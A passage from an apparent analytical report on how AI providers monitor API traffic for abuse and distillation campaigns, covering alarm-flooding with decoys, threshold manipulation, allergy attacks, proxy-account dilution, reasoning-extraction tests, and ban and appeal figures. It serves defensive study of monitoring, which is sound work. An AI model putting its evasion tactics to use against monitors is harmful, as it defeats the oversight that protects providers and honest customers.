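The most important gap in these experiments is the lack of honest customers who resemble attackers. In the 2026 stateful-monitor study, the attacks were hacking exercises and the background was mostly ordinary software and web tasks, so a monitor could separate them partly by subject. A real service would also have security companies testing their clients' systems, and perhaps 300 students working on the same hacking exercise from 300 accounts. The study treated such exercises as forbidden in order to have something realistic to detect, so it would have counted the students as a campaign. Its false positive rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the monitor would interrupt people who do this work legitimately.

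The simulated benign conversations also lacked the connections that real ones have. Customers of the same software company may send nearly identical prompts, and a new product can bring thousands of similar accounts in a day. These honest clusters could accumulate moderately suspicious records in a way that randomly sampled conversations would not. But real providers also have payment details and network addresses, which they can use to link accounts and which the monitor in the study lacked. The simulation may therefore underestimate both what a provider could detect and how many honest customers it would interrupt.

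A stream with attacks inserted at random can't show how long a monitor should retain information. The people behind real campaigns, such as the one Anthropic uncovered by connecting evidence from separate sessions, can pause, replace banned accounts and change their methods. Brown and colleagues measured time in harmful steps, so their results don't show whether the monitor would still connect two steps a month apart.

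The October benchmark has a different weakness, because one model wrote all its agent replies and simulated every tool result. That model had access to the goal of each conversation and might have written harmful ones in a recognisably different style. Pramod and colleagues checked for the giveaways they could think of, but others may remain. Testing on live traffic would remove this problem and give a realistic false positive rate, but not a reliable figure for recall, because a provider can't count the campaigns it missed.

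## Flooding a monitor with false alarms

An attacker who can't avoid a detector's alarms can try to make them useless by setting off far more of them. If the service acts on alarms automatically, it may then block legitimate customers. If people check the alarms first, they may run out of time before they reach the real abuse. If the operators raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, some abuse will no longer set off an alarm.

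### When reviewers run out of time

On an ordinary day, the example service raises 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are for abusive accounts. Suppose its reviewers can examine 10,500 alarms a day. At five minutes per alarm, that takes about 110 people working eight-hour days. They can review every alarm and would have time for 411 more.

If an attacker adds 5,000 decoy alarms, the total rises to 15,089. Reviewers who pick alarms at random now examine 69.6% of them, including about 63 of the 90 true ones:

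true alarms examined = 90 × 10,500 / (10,089 + 5,000) ≈ 63

Each additional decoy does less damage than the one before. Reducing the figure to 45 takes about 10,900 decoys, and reducing it to 9 takes about 95,000.

The 27 abusive accounts that reviewers miss may not escape for long. An account that the detector flags every day has a 30% chance of escaping review on any one day but only a 3% chance of escaping three days in a row. A flood therefore helps attackers most when they finish the abuse in less than a day or keep changing accounts.

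Reviewers could instead keep the leftover alarms and always take the oldest first. They would eventually examine every alarm, but the backlog would grow by 4,589 a day. After a week it would reach about 32,000, and new alarms would wait three days. Once the attacker stopped, catching up would take 78 days, because the reviewers were already working at 96% of their capacity before the flood and could clear only 411 old alarms a day.

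At five dollars per account, 5,000 decoy accounts cost $25,000. If reviewers ban every decoy they examine, replacements cost the attacker about $17,400 a day. Decoys that look suspicious but break no rules would be cheaper, because reviewers would clear them and the attacker could use them again. In the swamping attacks described earlier, honest customers set off the extra alarms, so banning those accounts would make things worse by shutting out honest customers.

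### Ranking and grouping alarms

Reviewers could examine the highest-scoring alarms first. Suppose the scores of abusive and legitimate accounts follow bell curves with the same spread. If the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the average abusive account scores 3.6 standard deviations above the average legitimate one. In the worst case, all 5,000 decoys outrank every other account. Reviewers waste 5,000 reviews on them, but the other 5,500 reviews go to the next-highest-scoring accounts, which include about 86 of the 90 abusive ones.

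Ranking alarms does worse than picking them at random if the ranking doesn't separate abusive accounts from the honest ones the detector also flagged. This could happen if a service ranked alarms by request volume and the abusive accounts sent no more requests than other flagged accounts.

The table shows how many of the 90 true alarms reviewers examine under each method. In the two ranked cases, the decoys rank above everything else.

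| How reviewers choose | 5,000 decoys | 10,000 decoys | 10,500 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63 | 47 | 46 |
| Ranked by score | 86 | 61 | 0 |
| Ranked by something unrelated to abuse | 49 | 4 | 0 |
| Grouped, with all decoys in one group | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Strict ranking fails abruptly. If 10,500 decoys rank at the top, reviewers who follow the ranking never reach the abusive accounts, while reviewers who pick accounts at random still find about half of them. However, a decoy must look flagrantly abusive to outrank everything else, so the service may be able to suspend it without a reviewer.

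Grouping works if the service can tell that the decoys share a source, such as a payment method. Reviewers can then treat all 5,000 decoys as one case, leaving 10,090 cases in total, which they have time to review. The attacker would need decoys from more than 411 apparently unrelated sources to leave any case unreviewed.

A large group of accounts can also hide abuse. If one abusive account shares a source with 5,000 harmless decoys, and a reviewer checks five accounts before dismissing the group, the chance of finding the abusive one is 0.1%.

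Grouping alerts can also discard evidence. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, where monitoring software combined repeated scans from one source into a single alert and left out the list of machines scanned. As a result, only 52% of 14.4 million alerts identified a target. The researchers recovered many of the missing targets from raw connection logs, raising the number of known target addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000, but the centre keeps those logs for only two years.

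Yang and colleagues also tried ranking machines by how rare their alerts were, adding up a rarity score for each kind of alert a machine set off in a day. Three real attacks all stood out, but three are too few to show how often the method works. This ranking should resist a simple flood, because thousands of similar decoys would make the kind of alert they set off common. But the decoys would also lower the ranking of any real abuse that set off the same kind of alert.

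Another approach is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them. For example, the service might review an account only if it sets off alarms on two days in the same week. If false alarms were independent from day to day, reviewers would see about 2,000 honest accounts a week, compared with about 70,000 false alarms now. But an honest customer with unusual habits will probably set off alarms repeatedly, and decoys can do so on purpose. Waiting also gives real abusers at least one more day.

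Ranking, grouping and waiting all apply to alarms the detector has already raised. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on rules for detecting network intrusions, cites earlier research that attributes much of the workload to rules that are not specific enough. More specific rules would also make decoys harder to produce, because an attacker would have to imitate real abuse more closely.

### Raising the threshold

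Raising the threshold until the alarms fit reviewers' capacity gives the same result at first as ranking by score. With 5,000 high-scoring decoys, the threshold in the bell-curve example rises from 2.33 to 2.55 standard deviations and recall falls from 90% to 86%. With 10,000 decoys, the threshold rises to 3.33 and recall falls to 61%.

A ranked list returns to normal as soon as the flood stops, but a raised threshold stays high until someone lowers it, so the attacker would no longer have to pay for decoys. After the flood of 10,000, the detector would raise only about 500 alarms a day. Reviewers would have plenty of time, and a much larger share of the alarms would be correct, so the monitor would seem to have improved even though it was missing 39 of the 100 abusive accounts.

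The damage done by raising the threshold depends on the decoys' scores. If they are all just above the original threshold, a tiny increase removes them with almost no loss of recall, but if they are far above it, the operators can raise the threshold a long way without removing any.

### Making a defence block legitimate traffic

A service that acts on alarms without human review has no reviewers to overwhelm, but an attacker may be able to trigger its automatic actions against honest customers. This has happened in tests of network defences against worms, programs that spread from computer to computer. These defences automatically create a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm, and block all traffic that matches it.

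In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) described what they called an allergy attack, in which an attacker sends traffic that can cause an automatic signature generator to produce signatures that match normal traffic. The defence then blocks the users it should protect.

Other researchers had suggested checking each new signature against a collection of known normal traffic. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) presented two attacks that this check can't stop, provided that normal traffic has certain common characteristics. The paper's analysis and experiments with two signature generators indicated that the attacks would block 10% to 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

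An AI service runs a similar risk if it automatically turns flagged prompts into blocking rules. Thousands of customers may send the same prompt template because they use the same software. If abusive requests contain that template, a rule based on it could block all of those customers. Testing the rule on saved traffic wouldn't reveal the mistake if the provider saved that traffic before the software came out. Researchers have also found that attackers can make some language-model safeguards refuse harmless requests.

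### How people cope with false alarms

The calculations above assume that reviewers judge correctly every alarm they open. There are good reasons to doubt this when most alarms are false.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. If a detector caught both and wrongly flagged one event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct. Axelsson argued that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such a detector, even with enough time to investigate every alarm. At the example service, 0.9% of alarms are correct before any attack and 0.6% after the 5,000 decoys arrive.

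His evidence for this came from studies in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He had no experiments from computer security.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) later tested the effect directly, using 52 volunteers from a university, many of them students. They judged alarms about users who had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. Here are the median results for the 51 participants whose data the researchers kept:

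| | Half the alarms false | 86% of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms recognised | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Most of the drop in the second row can be explained by the larger share of false alarms in the second group, without any decline in judgement. Someone who escalates 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would be right in 80% of escalations in the first group and about 39% in the second. The share of correct decisions was also almost the same in both groups, at about three-quarters. The extra time is therefore the more important result for a flood, since slower reviewers can examine fewer alarms.

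Neither group faced as high a share of false alarms as the example service, where 99.1% are false. The researchers note that an earlier phishing study found that detection fell only when 99% of the messages were harmless. This makes it more plausible that real reviewers would overlook some of the 63 true alarms they opened.

Working analysts also make mistakes. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed real alarms to 12 employees of a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely justify their decisions correctly. If the example service's reviewers wrongly confirmed 17% of its false alarms, they would take action against about 1,700 honest customers a day. The study was small and involved a different task,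 so this estimate only illustrates how much damage a modest error rate can do when nearly all alarms are false.

### Field evidence from security teams

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21 at seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming, and four disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99% of the alarms at one centre were false but said that staff still had to look at them.

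Most of those alarms were what another interviewee called benign triggers, correct matches with an innocent explanation. One customer sold a product called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because "drop table" is also a database command. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because it also covered real attacks.

This distinction may explain why the 18 security staff interviewed for another study didn't consider false positives a significant problem. They may have blamed the tool only when it matched something incorrectly.

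Alahmadi and colleagues also describe the 2013 theft of customers' card details from the retailer Target. A new tool detected the malicious software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to Minneapolis, where staff ignored it. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that feature. Many security teams have seen so many false alarms that they avoid automatic action for fear of disrupting the business. False alarms can therefore weaken both human review and automatic protection.

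The nine-person security team at the supercomputing centre in Illinois received about 25,000 network alerts a day between late 2020 and mid-2022. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of them, leaving about 13,800 a day, or roughly 1,500 per team member. Yang and colleagues linked only 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks. At least 49% were benign triggers, and 27% were failed attempts.

Outsiders caused some of the largest surges, apparently without trying to overload the team. One came in 2018 from a new version of Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that scanned the internet for more machines to infect. Another came in 2022, when many people scanned for a newly discovered flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

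More alerts did not guarantee a quick response. In one break-in, a hijacked database server set off about 1,100 alerts in three and a half hours before an analyst cut it off at 7:11 a.m. Across attacks with known times, discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 a.m., although more attacks began outside working hours. A reviewing capacity of 10,500 a day can therefore be misleading if few reviewers work at night.

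Four of the centre's 11 successful attacks in this period set off no network alerts, so clearing the backlog would not have exposed them. None of these field studies tested a deliberate flood, in which an attacker could choose the timing and make the decoys resemble real abuse.

### What carries over to AI services

The base-rate arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for rare abuse. The problem of benign triggers also applies, because a reviewer can tell a security company's tests from a criminal's attacks only by knowing who the customer is.

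Anyone can flood a network monitor by scanning the network, without an account, but flooding an AI provider's monitor usually requires accounts that someone has to open and often pay for. These accounts give the provider more ways to limit and group the decoy requests. An attacker that already runs thousands of accounts to copy a model could still use some of them to send decoys.

Providers can also use language models as the first reviewers. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic describes using versions of Claude as classifiers that check for specific kinds of violation during a conversation. Such classifiers don't get tired, and a provider can add computing power faster than it can hire people. The human error rates and reading times above therefore don't apply to them directly.

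But automated review may also make flooding easier if the provider cuts its human team to match the smaller workload. If a model settles 90% of the example service's alarms, people have to examine only about 1,009 a day. An attacker who can produce 500 cases a day that are too ambiguous for the model to settle then increases the reviewers' workload by about half.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

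Figures from live services show how many people a monitor's mistakes might affect. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which Anthropic updated in July, gives the company's latest totals for banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. The table also includes earlier totals from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
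|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

Bans increased almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table, while reversals increased about 25-fold. The number of appeals per ban hardly changed. Anthropic may have banned more legitimate customers by mistake or become more willing to reverse bans, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which. The totals also cover much more than anomaly detection, since Anthropic bans accounts for misuse, for violating its terms of service, and for signing up from unsupported countries.

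It would be wrong to conclude that only 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans, or 0.37%, were mistakes. A wrongful ban becomes a reversal only if the customer appeals and the reviewer recognises the mistake:

reversals of wrongful bans = wrongful bans × share appealed × share of those appeals upheld

Many wrongly banned customers may never appeal because they open a new account, move to a competitor or don't know how to complain. Anthropic requires customers who appeal to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. Nobody outside the company knows what percentage of wrongly banned customers appeal or how often they succeed, but if 10% appealed and reviewers upheld 80% of those appeals, 42,000 reversals would imply 525,000 wrongful bans, or 4.6% of all bans.

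One also cannot apply the success rate of appeals to all bans. That would give about 1.2 million wrongful bans in the first half of 2026, but people who have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal than people who have. Timing complicates the comparison too, since some reversals may relate to bans from an earlier period and some appeals may still be pending.

The 42,000 reversals are therefore at best a minimum for the number of wrongful bans. They may not be even that, because a reviewer may reinstate an abusive account by mistake or give a guilty customer a second chance.

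An attacker could also appeal its bans, which would distort these figures and delay decisions for honest customers. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day in the first half of 2026. If a network of 20,000 banned accounts appealed all at once, it would add about nine days' worth of appeals. Rejecting them would lower the percentage of appeals that succeed, making the company's bans look more accurate.

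## What providers and governments have reported from live services

Anthropic's ban totals combine copying campaigns with every other kind of abuse. Since February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures for individual copying campaigns, and US security agencies have issued an advisory about these campaigns. These disclosures are the best public evidence of how organised attackers spread traffic across accounts.

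### Anthropic's disclosures

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Moonshot used several types of account and several access routes, which made its accounts harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified the company by matching request metadata to the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider could use such a simultaneous switch to link accounts, though many honest customers also try a new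 model on the day it comes out.

Anthropic responded with classifiers for copying patterns, tools for finding coordinated accounts, and the tighter sign-up checks described earlier, but the copying continued on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, named seven Chinese firms. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose operation, mentioned earlier, peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Adding its figures for Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi gives a total of about 190 million exchanges, over periods of two weeks to three months.

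After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of proxy accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It also makes some suspicious customers verify their identity, and bans those who don't.

### OpenAI's disclosures

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working through a task. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the activity began at low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related prompts across a cluster of more than 15,000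 users, and said it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July.

The 4,000 users made up about 27% of that cluster. In Khilar's experiment, a provider that already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts could find nearly all the others. OpenAI may have had a similar advantage, but nobody can check how many accounts its search missed.

OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls and expanded its monitoring for related networks. It gave a broader account in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the company acts every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* adds that the pace increased significantly over the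 summer.

OpenAI uses classifiers to check individual requests and replies for extraction attempts, while its investigators look for coordinated campaigns in signals from requests and accounts. When investigators confirm a violation, OpenAI acts against the whole network.

### The US government's advisory

In April, a White House memo claimed that copying campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", ASIS International reported. The NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had copied versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

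According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would detect them. If one route fails, their software switches to another. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that copiers can divide their requests even when they target a single model, because Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to OpenAI's models. Amazon promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts and replies with the model's developer, so the developer may be unable to look for patterns in that text.

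The agencies recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large business. These signals fit another practice the agencies describe, in which whole teams of developers share premium subscriptions. But they would miss a network of accounts that each send little traffic, and they could flag an honest start-up that uses its full allowance on its first day.

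The agencies also recommend that companies share information with each other and subtly alter the replies they send to suspected copiers. A customer flagged by mistake might then receive slightly worse answers and may never find out, whereas one who loses an account knows and can appeal. Actual copiers are more likely to notice because, according to the agencies, they already test the quality of replies to detect countermeasures.

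### Requests per account

The table gives the average volume per account for the campaigns with enough published data. Most counts are approximate, and several are minimums.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February disclosure | 24,000 | 16 million | Unknown | 667 | Unknown |
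| Alibaba, peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 day | 860 | 860 |
| Zhipu, one copying operation | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 2,820 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, requests forwarded from its own customers | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 days | 56 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI's July peak | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

The daily averages range from 2 to 860. A provider could easily set a limit that affected accounts like Alibaba's. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to send 3 million a day. At the assumed price of five dollars each, they would cost $150,000, plus replacements for any that the provider banned. A large company could pay that, but the provider would have more chances to find shared payment methods or addresses in a bigger network.

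The same limit would not affect an account that sends 5.6 requests a day. Legitimate accounts at the example service average 10 requests a day, so a limit low enough to restrict the Moonshot accounts would also block the average legitimate customer.

Accounts that send so few requests also provide little evidence individually. In the earlier example, 10% of legitimate requests ask for step-by-step reasoning. If an account sends four requests and all of them ask for it, the chance that a legitimate account would do this is 1 in 10,000. The example service could accept a false positive rate of at most 1 in 11,000, so a rule that counted these requests could never flag an account after only four.

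OpenAI nevertheless found accounts that had sent about four matching requests each, probably because it was looking for a much more specific pattern than a request for reasoning. A provider can search all accounts for a pattern that honest customers almost never produce, without waiting for any account to send many requests.

### Why the averages can mislead

The overall average of 667 exchanges per account is a poor description of Moonshot's accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, they averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, and the accounts of the other two companies averaged fewer than 600. Moonshot's accounts would therefore have been much easier to restrict with a volume limit than the overall average suggests.

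The effect of a per-account limit also depends on how evenly a campaign spreads its requests across accounts. If a tenth of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's later campaign had sent 90% of the 300,000 requests, those 538 accounts would have averaged 50 requests a day, and the rest fewer than one. A limit of 20 a day would then have cut the campaign's traffic by more than half, even though the average account was far below it. If every account had sent the same number, the limit would have had no effect. The median, or the share of requests from the busiest tenth of accounts, would be more useful than the average for choosing limits.

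The February figures also have no stated duration. If the average account lasted ten days before Anthropic banned it or the copiers stopped using it, 667 exchanges would be about 67 a day. If it lasted 100 days, the rate would be less than 7 a day.

Some of the figures cover only part of what an account did. OpenAI's count of 16,000 requests includes only those that fit the extraction pattern, and the same users may have sent many others. Moonshot's 300,000 requests amount to 30,000 a day, but Anthropic attributed over 23 million exchanges to the company between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. If the same accounts sent some of the remaining traffic, their daily volume was higher than the table shows.

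Counting requests also ignores their length. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That averages about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 6 million to 17 million per account. A limit on tokens might therefore restrict some accounts that a limit on requests would not, although honest programmers also send very long requests.

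### Proxy networks that mix traffic

Many copiers buy access to AI models from proxy services, which resell it through large numbers of accounts. According to Anthropic, the network of more than 20,000 accounts mentioned earlier mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers (a form of dilution) to make detection harder.

With about 56 requests per account, as in Moonshot's later campaign, even moderate dilution can hide abuse. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a detector that judged each account separately would reach 90% recall only if nearly half of an account's 56 requests were abusive. Anthropic has not said what share of the network's traffic came from copiers, so these calculations can't show how well the mixing worked.

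A proxy service may also mix traffic simply because it has many customers. Anthropic found that some accounts Alibaba used were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A monitor that treated this account as one person might combine suspicious fragments from different customers, or overlook one customer's abuse among the others' ordinary work.

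The traffic can even come from people who don't know they are using the service. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' genuine requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

The requests relayed in DeepSeek's case probably didn't have the same distribution as the whole service's traffic, because Anthropic says DeepSeek selected customers who used certain programming tools. A monitor might flag a group of accounts for an unusually high share of programming requests. But comparing those accounts only with other programmers' accounts, which would normally reduce false alarms, would remove much of that difference.

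Hostile requests can also arrive through a real customer's account when an attacker steals its API key, the code that identifies the customer's software. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks to target other organisations. The account may have a verified owner and a long record of ordinary use, so identity checks at sign-up don't help. A sudden change in how the account is used could reveal the theft, but banning the account would also punish the victim.

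### Harmful projects that look ordinary in pieces

Providers have also reported attackers using a model to carry out harmful projects rather than to copy the model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign it had uncovered by connecting evidence from separate sessions, much as the stateful monitor tested by Brown and colleagues does automatically. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes the campaign to a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. It says that every class of attacker it has investigated since then, including lone individuals, has adopted this approach. Designers of monitors therefore can't assume that only large, well-funded groups will run such projects.

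In another case from the September report, a company in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played invented people, though the company advertised its service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked with at least 25,000 users, at about 170,000 messages a day. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic says that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the company made money from it.

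Most of the company's accounts belonged to proxy networks. Anthropic often finds such accounts through general checks for account abuse, so it may be able to stop an operation like this without understanding what the conversations are for. This wouldn't work if the operator used properly registered accounts.

### Resistance to extraction is not detection

OpenAI's November post describes an internal test in which AI models acted as attackers and tried to recover protected reasoning, adapting their methods to the system's responses. The resulting percentages do not measure how well OpenAI's monitoring works. The attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDiario reports that the success rate for reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

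These figures measure how often the attacks worked, not how often OpenAI detected them. A model could resist every attack while the monitor flagged none of the attackers' accounts, or the monitor could flag all of those accounts after the attacks had succeeded. OpenAI's 0.2% is therefore neither the share of attackers it misses nor the share of honest customers it wrongly flags.

Monitoring is still useful when a model resists nearly every attack, because attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, 16,000 attempts would produce about 32 successes. The attackers in OpenAI's test were also automated, and people might find methods that the automated attackers missed.

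Copiers can also train on ordinary answers, which a provider has to show its customers. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on exact reasoning and one on what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After initial training, the student trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tasks. After further training, the other student did better except with the largest amount of computing power tested. Hiding the reasoning may make copying less effective, but providers still need to detect large-scale collection of ordinary answers.

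### Disputes over who was responsible

The accused companies and the Chinese government dispute some of these claims. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' allegations on 9 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique.

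Neither response settles the claims about fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's denial was about how it made one model and came before Anthropic and OpenAI published their September accusations. The ministry is right that distillation is common, but a company can use a legitimate technique on data it obtained by fraud.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot. OpenAI did confirm related weaknesses that independent researchers had reported, which supports the claim that extraction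 was possible but not the claim about who attempted it.

Anthropic has given more detail about its evidence. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own services. This is stronger evidence than network addresses alone, especially when several companies use the same proxy service. But outsiders can't inspect the metadata behind these claims, so they have to trust Anthropic's interpretation.

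The dates in the agencies' advisory don't fit together as written. The agencies claim that DeepSeek copied several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. They also state that R1 came out in early 2025, months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. If the agencies also relied on the companies' own data, their advisory provides less independent support for the companies' claims than it appears to.

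Google was more cautious about naming those responsible, and CNAS notes that it did not explicitly identify particular actors. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage.

A provider can correctly detect and stop an abusive network even if it is wrong about who runs it. Mistakes in attribution matter more when the provider uses attribution to decide which other accounts to ban, as Anthropic now does. If the provider attributed a shared proxy service to the wrong company, it could ban unrelated customers of that service along with the copiers.

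### How much the monitors missed

All these reports count only campaigns that the providers caught. CNAS thinks the true volume of copying is probably far larger than the disclosed figures. This can't be confirmed from those figures, because they don't show what share of the copying providers caught. For example, Anthropic would have missed about 2,700 accounts if the 24,000 it found were 90% of those involved in copying, and 216,000 if they were 10%.

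The increase from 16 million exchanges in February to about 190 million in September is also hard to interpret. Copying may have grown, but Anthropic had built new detection tools in the meantime, so part of the increase may be activity it would have missed before. The two totals also cover different companies and periods.

The providers have an interest in how people read these numbers. In its February post, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for US restrictions on chip exports to China. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the US government to act on distillation, and that Trump administration officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. These interests give the companies a reason to publicise large campaigns and little reason to publicise their own mistakes, though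 they don't make the figures wrong.

The reports give no false positive rates either. If OpenAI banned or restricted 10,000 accounts in a week, its weekly total would be the same whether 100 or 1,000 of them belonged to honest customers.

A correct ban may not show that a monitor recognised harmful use. In a 30-day search of activity associated with institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned some researchers working on toxins because they had evaded its regional restrictions, not because of what they requested. Its classifiers had let most of that work through by design, because the research could lead to medicines as well as weapons. A provider that counted these bans as detected misuse would overstate how well its monitor recognises dangerous requests.

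Toner (2026), an outside observer, was similarly cautious in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. She said that the leading American companies monitor and prevent misuse "with mixed success" and are improving, but she didn't supply the missing rates. She added that they have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use, so a provider could miss less abuse by accepting more inconvenience for honest customers.

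## Building a monitor that tolerates hostile traffic

A provider that designs its monitor to be tested can measure the error rates missing from those reports. Suppose the example service, with its million honest accounts and 10 million requests a day, already uses robust estimators for its baseline. It still has to control whose traffic enters that baseline, how many accounts one attacker can hold, and how much the attacker can learn about the detector.

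### A vetted reference set

The trusted reference sample that Zhang and colleagues proposed would come from customers whose identity and business the service has checked. Comparing every new baseline with this sample limits slow poisoning, because a baseline that an attacker has shifted over weeks will have moved away from it. Kloft and Laskov's rule for stopping updates could use the same sample.

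The main difficulty is the number of checks required. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is no higher than 0.009%, the service needs about 33,000 vetted accounts with no false alarms among them. At half an hour per check, that is about a year's work for eight people. With 5,000 accounts and no false alarms, the service can show only that the rate is below about 0.06%, or 600 false alarms per million accounts.

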